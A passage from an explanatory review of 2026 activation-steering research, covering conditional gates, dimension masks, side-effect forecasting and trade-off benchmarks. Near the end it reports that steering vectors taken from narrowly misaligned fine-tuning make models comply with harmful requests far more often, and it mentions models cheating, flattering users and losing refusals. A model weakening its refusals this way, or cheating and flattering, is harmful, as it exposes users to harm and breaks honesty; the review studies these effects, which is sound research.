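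CAST raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 46 to 91 per cent in Qwen 1.5 Chat and from 19 to 83 per cent in Hermes 2 Pro. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by only one or two percentage points, but the harmless test prompts came from the same general collection as those used to build the gate, and most of them have little in common with a harmful request. The gate did worse when categories were close in meaning. When Lee and colleagues reversed the comparison, so that the model answered one category of prompt and refused the rest, the method worked better for hate speech, which differs sharply from the other categories, than for legal opinions.

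### A graded gate

A threshold treats a borderline activation the same as a clear case. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a probability. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic classifier at each layer and uses its output as the gate:

g(h) = σ(w·h + b)

h′ = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

T can be any steering transformation, such as adding a vector or applying a learned affine map. If the classifier gives a token a 0.1 probability of being unwanted text, the token gets a tenth of the full edit.

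The classifier needs only 32 unwanted sentences and 32 control sentences, which are examples the edit should leave alone. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues average the activations over each sentence, compress them to five principal components to limit overfitting, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. The control sentences need not show the target behaviour. If the goal is to replace unwanted text with a refusal, for example, the controls should be ordinary sentences rather than refusals, or the classifier may not learn to leave ordinary text alone.

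They also trained the gates together with the affine maps of LinEAS. One term of the loss rewards making unwanted activations resemble wanted ones, and a second penalises any change to the control activations. Without the second term, the gates stayed close to 1 for everything, because nothing penalised unnecessary steering.

### Trade-off curves and capability budgets

A gate should allow stronger steering for the same damage, so comparing methods at a single strength is not very informative. Researchers instead run each method at many strengths and plot the unwanted behaviour against some measure of damage. One method is better than another if it does less damage at every level of the unwanted behaviour. To reduce the curve to one number, researchers can set a capability budget, which is the maximum damage allowed, and report the lowest rate of unwanted behaviour within it.

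Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues allowed perplexity on Wikipedia sentences to rise by at most 5 per cent, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style multiple-choice test, to fall by at most 3 per cent. Within that budget, they measured the toxicity of the text each model wrote (in per cent):

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
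| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Fixed vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Fixed vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

DSAS improved both kinds of steering in all three models. CAST beat the fixed vector in the two Qwen models but did much worse in Gemma 2.

This budget misses damage to the text a model writes while the gate is open. A good gate stays nearly shut on Wikipedia sentences and exam questions, so a gated method can use a high strength before either test registers any damage. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues give an example in which they steered a model away from mentioning bananas. When the prompt was the opening of a fairy tale, the model continued it normally with the gated vector but wrote about programming with the ungated one. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, however, the model with the gated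 vector avoided bananas but wrote incoherent text about numbered text files. A toxicity classifier would probably rate such text as non-toxic, so some of the measured reduction in toxicity could come from incoherent output.

### Learning the strength itself

A classifier's confidence that text is unwanted need not match the amount of steering that works best. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn the amount directly. Their method, CLAS, published in April 2026, keeps a fixed unit vector d at each layer and makes the strength a linear function of the activation:

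h′ = h + (w·h + b) d

With w = (0.5, −1) and b = 2, the edit adds 1.5 units of d to the activation (1, 1) and −0.5 units to (3, 4), so it steers them in opposite directions. HyperSteer also adapts to the prompt, but it generates a new vector each time, whereas CLAS changes only how much of d it adds.

This is the simpler variant of LoReFT with one row and a fixed direction. Hsu and colleagues first find d by training a classifier on up to 200 labelled prompts. They then learn w and b at every layer by maximising the probability of the desired answers to ten prompts.

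They tested CLAS on 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and avoiding repetition. These are the average scores with the same vectors throughout:

| Model | Fixed strength | DSAS | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 67.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 76.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 75.4 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 49.0 | 58.9 |

The gain from CLAS depended on the task. It raised the average from 42 to 76 per cent on arithmetic but only from 86 to 87.5 per cent on positive sentiment, and it did slightly worse than a fixed strength on pompous vocabulary. The fixed strength was also the same at every layer, so part of the advantage may come from varying the strength between layers.

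In Hsu and colleagues' tests, DSAS was hardly better than a fixed strength, although it clearly helped in its own paper, which measured something different. Hsu and colleagues scored how well the model showed the target behaviour on prompts where they always wanted it, so a gate that decides when to steer could help little. They also point out that DSAS scales all its gates by one number, which can't adapt to how activation sizes vary between layers.

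Every answer in CLAS's training data shows the target behaviour, so CLAS is not trained to reduce the steering strength to zero on unrelated text. It does learn to vary the strength within an answer. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to return three labelled fields, and CLAS made one field more positive and another more negative while leaving a copied passage intact, which no fixed strength could do.

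### Combining several gates

Suppose a model should answer in Polish and also be formal. One could add the two edits together, but each gate learned its strengths on activations that the other had not changed. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, published in October, train the gates together. The combined edit is

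h′ = h + (w₁·h + b₁) d₁ + (w₂·h + b₂) d₂

They first train each gate alone, as in CLAS. Then they switch on both edits and train both gates on answers that have both properties.

They evaluated 126 pairs, each combining one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours, on nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The score is the harmonic mean of how well the answer meets each requirement and how relevant it is:

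| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one frozen | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the two gates were large at the same tokens far more often after joint training, but had the same sign less often (39 per cent of the time, down from 71). So at many tokens the best combination steers towards one property and slightly away from the other. Tuning the two strengths separately would not find this combination.

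Gurgurov and colleagues also needed a penalty that pulls each gate's output towards the best constant strength. Without it, performance fell substantially because the gates could shrink towards zero. The penalty makes the gates more reliable but less selective. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning that need no steering, two Llama models averaged 70.7 per cent unsteered, 63.9 with a jointly trained pair of gates and 41.6 with a pair of fixed strengths. The gates avoided most of the damage, but gates that switched off on these questions would have avoided all of it. Each combination also needs its own training run, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

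### Learning which dimensions to steer

A gate controls when the edit happens, but when the gate is open, the edit still uses the whole vector. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, learn a mask that restricts the edit to some of the dimensions. Their method, CAS-BiPO, builds on the preference method BiPO. Each training example has a question, a response that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Adding the vector should raise the probability of the first response relative to the second, and subtracting it should do the reverse. CAS-BiPO trains the vector v together with a soft mask whose entries lie between 0 and 1, then rounds each entry to 0 or 1 for steering.

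A penalty on the size of the mask encourages zeros. Its weight adapts during training:

λ = λ₀ exp(γ(τ − ρ))

where ρ is the share of entries near zero so far and τ is the target share. With γ = 5 and a target of 0.9, the weight is 90 times λ₀ when no entry is near zero, and it falls to λ₀ when the mask reaches the target.

The mask kept more than the 10 to 30 per cent of dimensions that Doan and colleagues describe, which was only the target. In the ablation on power-seeking, the mask ended with 66 to 68 per cent zeros whether the target was 70, 80 or 90 per cent, so it kept about a third of the dimensions. For two other behaviours it kept 43 to 45 per cent. The loss formula may explain this, because it flips the sign of the penalty whenever a training step subtracts the vector. About half the steps therefore reward a larger mask, which tends to cancel the effect of the other half.

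Steering was nearly as strong with the mask as without it. On a scale from 1 to 4, the full vector raised power-seeking to 2.94 and the masked versions raised it to between 2.86 and 2.87. For wealth-seeking, the full vector raised the score to 3.98 and the masked versions to 3.96. Subtracting the masked vectors suppressed wealth-seeking more than subtracting the full vector, with scores of 1.12 to 1.14 compared with 1.40.

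It is less clear that the mask finds the dimensions that carry the behaviour. Doan and colleagues steered at layer 15 and found that the masked dimensions, 26.7 per cent of the total in this run, accounted for 94.3 per cent of the change in activations at layer 16. But the residual stream passes the edit on to layer 16, so most of the change would be in the masked dimensions even if they had nothing to do with power-seeking. In the main experiments, Doan and colleagues also used test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, and did not measure whether the mask protects other abilities.

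### Two tests for every dimension

CAS-BiPO's mask is the same for every token. *GAPS*, published in September 2026, combines a fixed mask with one that changes at every step:

h′ = h + α g(h) (m_static ⊙ m_dynamic(h) ⊙ v)

Here g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, and v is the difference-in-means vector pointing towards the wanted examples. Neither mask requires gradient descent.

The static mask keeps the dimensions that distinguish the two sets of examples. For each dimension, it uses the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one, a quantity known as the AUROC. A dimension with no information about the concept has an AUROC of 0.5. With N₁ unwanted and N₂ wanted examples, chance alone makes the estimate vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

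√((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁N₂))

The mask keeps a dimension if its AUROC is more than seven of these standard deviations from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.0154, so it keeps dimensions with an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61.

With more data, the rule lets smaller differences pass. The toxicity experiment used 5,000 examples of each kind, so an AUROC of 0.54 was enough. If the values follow normal distributions with equal spread, that corresponds to a difference in means of only 0.14 standard deviations. The difference is real, but a single value is almost useless for judging whether the text is toxic.

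The dynamic mask then looks at the current value of each remaining dimension. It models the values on unwanted and wanted examples as two normal distributions, and steers the dimension only if the current value is likelier under the unwanted one. Take a dimension with a mean of 2 on unwanted examples and 0 on wanted ones, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. The vector's entry for this dimension is 0 − 2 = −2. With α = 1 and the gate g open:

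| Current value | Density, unwanted | Density, wanted | Probability of unwanted | After GAPS | After the full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.004 | 0.242 | 0.02 | −1 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.352 | 0.27 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.352 | 0.130 | 0.73 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 0.004 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |

The boundary lies at 1, halfway between the means. The mask does not change values already typical of wanted text, which the full vector would push further out. It also creates a jump, since a value of 0.99 stays the same while 1.01 becomes −0.99.

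The calculation assumes that unwanted and wanted text are equally common. If only one context in ten were unwanted, the boundary would move from 1 to 2.1, and GAPS would steer less often. *GAPS* leaves the choice of these prior probabilities to future work.

Unequal spreads can make the mask move some values away from both means. If the standard deviation on unwanted examples is 2 instead of 1, very low values also become more likely under the unwanted distribution than under the wanted one, because the unwanted distribution is wider. The mask then steers values below −2.57 as well as those above 1.24, so a value of −3 would move to −5. Only about 1 per cent of unwanted examples and half a per cent of wanted ones fall below −2.57, but a model has thousands of dimensions, so some may still be affected.

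### How well GAPS works

The researchers tested GAPS on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, steering at layer 15. For toxicity, each model wrote ten continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts, and a classifier labelled them. For concept removal, the researchers tried to stop the model from mentioning one of seven things, such as clouds, churches or balloons, and another language model judged the text. The limits were again a 5 per cent rise in perplexity on Wikipedia and a 3 per cent fall in the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU.

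Without steering, 6.52 per cent of Gemma-3's continuations and 6.42 per cent of Qwen-3's were toxic. The table gives the lowest rates within the budget. For concept removal, the figures are percentages of the unsteered rate.

| Task and model | Gate | Gate alone | With static mask | With dynamic mask | With both (GAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-3 | CAST | 3.70 | 2.78 | 3.06 | 2.14 |
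| Toxicity, Gemma-3 | DSAS | 3.52 | 2.06 | 1.26 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity, Qwen-3 | CAST | 3.56 | 3.20 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Toxicity, Qwen-3 | DSAS | 4.06 | 3.18 | 1.86 | 2.32 |
| Concepts, Gemma-3 | CAST | 64.7 | 69.9 | 46.4 | 49.5 |
| Concepts, Gemma-3 | DSAS | 68.0 | 71.3 | 56.2 | 53.1 |
| Concepts, Qwen-3 | CAST | 66.8 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Concepts, Qwen-3 | DSAS | 66.4 | 63.9 | 60.4 | 59.2 |

GAPS improved on the gate alone in all eight rows. Most of the gain comes from the dynamic mask, which beat the static mask in seven rows and the full combination in two. The researchers also tried a simpler dynamic rule, which steers a dimension whenever its value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the unwanted distribution's mean. This rule did worse than the dynamic mask in every row because it ignores how well the wanted distribution fits that value.

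The best result, 0.48 per cent, is 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000, compared with 176 for DSAS alone and 326 without steering. The researchers chose the static mask's threshold of seven standard deviations on this same setting, which could have inflated the improvement. But the other thresholds they tried gave between 0.40 and 0.70 per cent, so the choice of threshold can't explain the gap.

The budget limits damage but does not make it equal across methods. DSAS alone had a perplexity of 15.8 at its best toxicity rate, slightly better than the unsteered model's 16.1, while DSAS with GAPS had a perplexity of 16.5. Part of the gain from adding GAPS may therefore come from using more of the budget. The objection to the DSAS budget also applies here, because toxic prompts open the gate and neither capability test examines the text written under full steering.

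The gains were smaller on Qwen-3 than on Gemma-3. GAPS with DSAS cut Qwen-3's toxicity rate from 4.06 to 2.32 per cent and Gemma-3's from 3.52 to 0.48 per cent. On concept removal, Qwen-3 improved by 5 to 7 points and Gemma-3 by about 15. The methods ranked in the same order on toxicity when the researchers steered at layer 18 instead. Both models are small by current standards, and two models are too few to tell whether size, training or something else explains the difference.

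### A gate that misfires

Most tests of gates use ordinary text that looks nothing like the unwanted text. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) provides harder test cases for edits that make a model refuse harmful requests. For each harmful prompt, it includes ten similar but harmless prompts generated for the test, five with the same structure and five that reuse its key words. A selective edit should not change the model's answers to the harmless prompts.

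| Model | Method | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 97.1% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed vector | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | No steering | 98.8% | |
| Gemma-3-4B | CAST | 76.8% | −0.52 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Fixed vector | 28.4% | −17.20 |

CAST did far less harm than the fixed vector, but it still made the models refuse about a quarter of these harmless prompts. MMLU scores alone would have suggested almost no side effects. Shared structure caused more of these misfires than shared words did in Llama, while the reverse was true in Gemma.

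MMLU is an easy test for a gate. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* uses a gate that weakens steering on activations unlike a reference set. In one experiment, the reference set came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In one model, the gate let through 85 per cent of the steering on TruthfulQA itself, 50 and 31 per cent on two sets of general-knowledge questions, 7 per cent on school arithmetic and none on MMLU. A budget that included harmless prompts close to the boundary would test a gate much better.

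When DSAS's classifier can't separate the two sets, its output stays near 0.5 and the edit is applied at about half strength whatever the input. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues regard this as a safe fallback because the result is no worse than ordinary steering. But the protection disappears without any visible failure, so users need to check the classifier's accuracy on new kinds of input. The method can also skip layers where accuracy is low.

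### Dimensions that only make sense together

GAPS evaluates each dimension separately, but a concept can depend on how dimensions combine. In the LEACE example where h₂ = h₁ + z, h₂ − h₁ equals the concept z. The static mask would discard h₁, because h₁ carries no information about z by itself. The dynamic mask would use only h₂, which is 0 for half of the unwanted activations and half of the wanted ones. Since 0 lies midway between the two groups' means, GAPS would leave half of the unwanted activations unsteered.

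Weak dimensions raise a similar problem. In the toxicity experiment, a dimension with an AUROC of 0.54 only just passes the static mask. Its value would be on the toxic side of the boundary for about 53 per cent of toxic examples and 47 per cent of non-toxic ones, so the dynamic mask would do little better than chance on that dimension. Hundreds of weak dimensions could together identify toxic text reliably, but the dynamic mask doesn't combine their evidence. Only the gate g does this, by reading the whole activation.

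The masks also change the direction of the edit from token to token. Even if v points exactly along a concept, removing some of its entries generally turns it away from that concept and can give it a component along an unrelated direction.

### The wrong vector

Gates and masks only select from the vector they receive. If the vector mixes the intended behaviour with something else, even a perfect gate lets both through whenever it opens. For example, the vector that Meek and colleagues used against cheating also pushed the model to finish and submit its work. With a gate that opened only when the model was about to cheat, the vector would not have affected other contexts, but it would still have pushed the model to submit at those moments. A mask helps only if the two effects use different dimensions.

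Learning the steering strength can mask a wrong choice of vector. When Hsu and colleagues replaced their trained vectors with random ones in Qwen2.5-7B, the random vectors averaged 32.0 per cent across 11 tasks at a fixed strength and 72.4 per cent with strengths learned by CLAS. Trained vectors at a fixed strength averaged 65.1 per cent. In the other three models, random vectors with learned strengths did worse than trained vectors at a fixed strength, but about twice as well as random vectors at a fixed strength. Training can apparently use almost any direction to influence later layers if the strength can vary at every token and layer.

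Good steering with CLAS is therefore weak evidence that its vector represents the concept. Hsu and colleagues tested this separately by measuring how accurately each direction detects the concept in new prompts. Averaged over layers in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 96 per cent for the trained vectors and 66 per cent for random ones. The directions learned by LoRA and the LoReFT variant reached only 71 and 69 per cent, even though both methods steered well.

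## Which other behaviours change when one behaviour is steered?

A vector that steers its target behaviour well may also change behaviours that nobody thought to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, published in August 2026, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to putting comments in code, affects all the others. It tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

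### Building the matrix

The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and added multiples of it at one middle layer of the model. They first found the widest range of strengths, from negative (away from the behaviour) to positive (towards it), at which the text stayed coherent. They then tried five evenly spaced strengths on 96 prompts and generated four answers to each prompt at each strength. The prompts included coding tasks, ambiguous requests and messages from upset users, because a behaviour can change only where it could appear. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

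For each steered behaviour i and measured behaviour j, they fitted a straight line to the scores on each prompt and averaged the slopes:

Mᵢⱼ = average over prompts of Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Here α is the steering strength, ᾱ is its average and s is the score for behaviour j. Suppose the scores at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 2.0, 2.2, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.3. The slope is 0.08 points per unit of strength. Multiplying it by the width of the range, 4, gives a side effect of 0.32 points.

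The slopes form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Some vectors did not reliably change their own target behaviour, so the three models had 52, 52 and 47 usable rows.

After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found a significant side effect in 33 to 50 per cent of pairs, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour, depending on the model. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, so the change from the unsteered model would be about half that. Some effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policies raised initiative (offering suggestions the user did not ask for) by 1.09 points. Steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92.

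Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This small control makes noise in the ratings an unlikely explanation. However, like other comparisons with random directions, it can't show whether a side effect is specific to one vector.

The ratings are a weaker point. A second judge model from another family ranked the answers almost identically (correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement reached the planned level for only four. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single entry.

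### One pattern behind many side effects

In all three models, a single pattern explained about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix. In such a pattern, each entry is the product of two numbers:

Mᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

The value aᵢ measures how far steering behaviour i pushes the model along the pattern, and bⱼ measures how behaviour j responds to that push. The pattern runs from elaboration to terseness. At the elaborate end, the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and explains more background. At the terse end, it writes punchier text and answers only what the user asked.

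The values of aᵢ correlate at 0.93 or more with how much each vector lengthens the answers. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the statistical effect of length from the scores, which suggests that the judge wasn't simply giving long answers higher marks. It was also far weaker without steering, where the strongest pattern in the ratings explained only 9 to 10 per cent of their variance. So the vectors seem to change how much the model elaborates.

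The way researchers build steering vectors may contribute to changes in answer length. Prompts that elicit thorough answers usually also elicit longer ones, so a vector computed as a difference in means reflects both properties. Comparing the length of steered and unsteered answers would be an easy first check for this kind of side effect.

For 43 to 50 per cent of the significant side effects, the elaboration pattern accounts for less than half of the effect. In the Gemma models, it also explains less of the change in safety-related behaviours than in other behaviours.

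### Side effects with opposite signs

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it more open about its uncertainty, but steering it towards openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly changed the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs in the two directions. The reversals are unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers split the prompts randomly into halves, at least 95 per cent of these pairs kept both signs in both halves.

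The elaboration pattern can produce a reversal by itself. As an invented example, suppose thoroughness has a = 1 and b = 1, while openness about uncertainty has a = −0.5 and b = 1. Steering thoroughness then changes openness by 1 × 1 = 1, while steering openness changes thoroughness by −0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Longer answers leave more room to express doubts, but a vector for expressing doubts might make answers shorter. The study doesn't establish that this happened in Gemma.

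A common shortcut for predicting side effects is to compare the two steering vectors by cosine similarity. This can't work for reversed pairs, because the predicted effect of steering A on B is always the same as that of steering B on A, so at least one of the signs must be wrong. Any other symmetric measure has the same problem.

Cosine similarity explained 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit in the three models. The best variant for each model explained 22, 23 and 19 per cent, but identifying it required the measured side effects. Reversals can't fully explain these low figures, since at least 74 per cent of the mutual pairs had matching signs. Cosine similarity also doesn't account for how later layers process the vector.

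A low cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction also did not show that a vector was safe. Across the three models, that similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

To do better, the researchers built a forecast from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. They fitted a linear map W that predicts the activation four or five layers after the edit from the activation at the edited layer. For each behaviour, they also trained a probe, a linear model that predicts the judge's score from the later activation. If rⱼ holds the probe's weights, the forecast is

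predicted effect of i on j = rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

The map W transforms the steering vector, and the probe measures the result. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W turns them into (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If the probe for A measures the first coordinate and the probe for B measures the second, steering A raises B by 0.5, while steering B lowers A by 0.5. The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, which would suggest that steering either behaviour has no effect on the other.

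The main test covered 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The researchers took the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest and checked whether it had the sign right:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |

Always guessing the more common sign was right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. The forecast was clearly more accurate than that, but its lead over cosine similarity was small enough that it could be due to chance.

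The forecast's advantage is clearer in ranking the side effects of a new vector from most negative to most positive. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to a correlation between 0.83 and 0.91. The forecast also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector, because it needs only a probe for the behaviour it predicts.

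The forecast misses too many large effects to serve as a safety check. The tenth of effects it flagged included only 18 to 23 per cent of the largest ones, although it had the sign right for at least 90 per cent of those it caught. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change under steering found more of the large effects, but this requires having already steered the model many times. The forecast can help decide what to test first, but it does not justify skipping a test when it predicts no large effect.

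Most of the error comes from the probes. Giving them the actual change in activations instead of the predicted one noticeably improved the forecast in only one of the three models. The probes may be inaccurate because they were trained on ordinary activations, and steering can produce unusual ones.

### Addition and projection compared

These results all come from adding vectors. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested both addition and projection. Their benchmark, called SteeringControl in a 2025 version, groups 18 datasets into nine areas. Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a few areas, including hallucination and bias, and measured changes in all the others.

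Two of the five methods use projection. DIM projects out a difference-in-means direction throughout the network. ACE does so at one layer and then adds back the average component along that direction, taken from the negative examples, which is much like replacing a dimension with its mean instead of zero. The other three add a vector. CAA uses a difference in means from two-option questions, PCA uses the first principal component of the activations, and LAT uses the first principal component of differences between randomly paired activations.

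The benchmark measures side effects by what it calls entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

The average runs over the datasets outside the target area. If three scores change by 3, −4 and 0 points, the entanglement is √(25/3), or 2.9 points. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out, so Siu and colleagues also report how much of the squared change was harmful. These are averages over methods and models:

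| Area measured | Steering against hallucination | Harmful share | Steering against bias | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 6.9 points | 90% | 3.4 points | 93% |
| Social behaviour | 4.2 | 62% | 3.7 | 67% |
| Honesty and factuality | 3.1 | 61% | 3.1 | 76% |
| Bias | 2.9 | 83% | (target) | |
| Hallucination | (target) | | 2.2 | 52% |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 91% | 0.8 | 85% |

Social behaviour here includes flattering users, claiming human feelings and prolonging conversations. Reasoning barely changed, so a developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of the side effects.

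Across all the experiments, harmful changes were more frequent than beneficial ones (515 against 343) and also larger, making up 84.3 per cent of the total squared change. These figures exclude political opinions, which have no correct direction. Steering against hallucination moved those opinions by as much as 28 points to the left in one model and 25 to the right in another.

Siu and colleagues compared methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. Effectiveness is the percentage of the gap to a perfect score that steering closed. For example, raising a score from 80 to 84 per cent closes 20 per cent of the gap. A negative ratio means steering made the target behaviour worse.

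| Method | Operation | Hallucination (Gemma, Llama, Qwen) | Bias (Gemma, Llama, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Projection | −0.66, 0.30, 0.49 | 5.22, 5.61, 6.88 |
| ACE | Projection | −0.96, 0.33, 1.20 | 2.00, 4.19, 2.15 |
| CAA | Addition | 0.04, 0.79, 0.24 | −0.41, 4.26, −0.05 |
| PCA | Addition | −0.79, 1.76, 0.58 | 1.77, 2.13, 5.31 |
| LAT | Addition | −0.31, 0.20, 0.92 | 7.05, 1.42, 8.37 |

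Neither projection nor addition has a consistent advantage. Projection methods have the best ratio in two of the six combinations of target and model, and additive methods in the other four. That is about the split to expect when three of the five methods are additive. The high ratios for bias come more from small side effects than from strong steering, since even successful methods closed less than 20 per cent of the gap.

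The methods also use different directions and act on different layers and tokens, so differences in the table can't be attributed solely to projecting instead of adding. Two results from Llama suggest that the direction matters at least as much as the operation. PCA and CAA both add a vector, but when the target was unsupported factual claims, PCA made the model contradict supplied documents less often and CAA made it do so more often. ACE and CAA use different operations but similar kinds of direction. When Siu and colleagues used them to improve moral judgement, both reduced contradictions of supplied documents and increased bias and unsupported claims.

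Restricting the intervention made a clearer difference. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1. For hallucination, dropping this filter made steering more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. Replacing the filter with a gate like CAST's usually kept the effectiveness and reduced the side effects. The gate did badly for bias because the test prompts resembled ordinary ones and the gate opened too often.

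### Why the operation can matter

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a formula that helps separate the operation from the direction. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along the directions f of all other features:

damage = average of (f · (h′ − h))² = (h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so they substitute the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, the same kind of matrix from which conceptors are built. If Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, moving one unit along the first dimension costs 9 and moving one unit along the second costs 1. Their method keeps the activation's length fixed and, among all vectors with a chosen cosine similarity to the target direction, picks the one with the least damage.

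In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between this measure and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But stronger steering increases the damage and usually lowers accuracy, so steering strength alone could explain much of the correlation. Like cosine similarity, the formula also does not account for what later layers do with the change.

This quadratic measure of damage still shows how addition and projection differ when they use the same unit direction v. Let c = vᵀΣv. Adding α units of v does α²c of damage to every activation, while projecting v out of an activation h does (v·h)²c, which depends on how much of v is present. With v = (0.8, 0.6), adding 2 units does 4c of damage to both (3, 4) and (1, 1), while projection does about 23c to the first and 2c to the second. If the component along v is small in contexts without the targeted behaviour, projection should therefore disturb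 them less than addition does. Projection can do more damage than addition where that component is large for other reasons.

Suppression, like projection, changes an activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself. It multiplies each coordinate hᵢ by mᵢ, a change of (mᵢ − 1)hᵢ, so it does little where a dimension is near zero and a lot where the dimension is an outlier. The formula gives the size of the change in the activation, but not which behaviours change. The study of 67 behaviours tested only addition, and Siu and colleagues tested only addition and projection, so neither provides evidence about scaling dimensions or learned features towards zero.

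### Harmful answers from a narrow vector

Siu and colleagues found that some interventions weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when they target something else. In a related problem called emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly in unrelated areas.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether an added vector could have the same effect. They took vectors that captured how such narrow training had changed a model's activations and added them to the original model. In six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the share of coherent, harmful answers to requests on a wide range of other topics rose from less than 5 per cent to between about 10 and 60 per cent. This share was higher than in the fine-tuned models. Vectors from training on good examples of the same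 task did not cause a comparable increase, so the effect depends on what the vector encodes.

The share rose with steering strength at first, then fell to zero, by which point almost none of the text was coherent. The fall was therefore not a return to safe behaviour, and a test at a single high strength could make a harmful vector look harmless.

Cao and colleagues measured whether models complied with harmful requests, which is narrower than the word "misalignment" suggests. The original work on emergent misalignment used open-ended questions, and its models could give disturbing answers to those while still refusing direct requests for harm. The steering result is therefore closer to weakened refusal than to a general change in the model's values. The vectors also came from models that training had already made less safe, so the result shows that adding a vector can transfer this kind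 of damage, but not that an ordinary vector for tone or honesty would cause it.

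## Why does steering fail on some inputs or make text incoherent?

Steering can work well on average and still do nothing or backfire on many inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how often this happens in Llama 2-7B-Chat across 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, it computed a difference-in-means vector from 250 multiple-choice questions and added that vector at layer 13. It then tested on 500 new questions whether steering raised the score of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer.

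Steering had the intended effect on average, but it shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the individual questions. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour. A vector with no consistent effect would shift the model the wrong way on about half the questions, so the worst cases look more like a failure to steer than a consistent opposite effect. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's answer.

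### Two predictors of success

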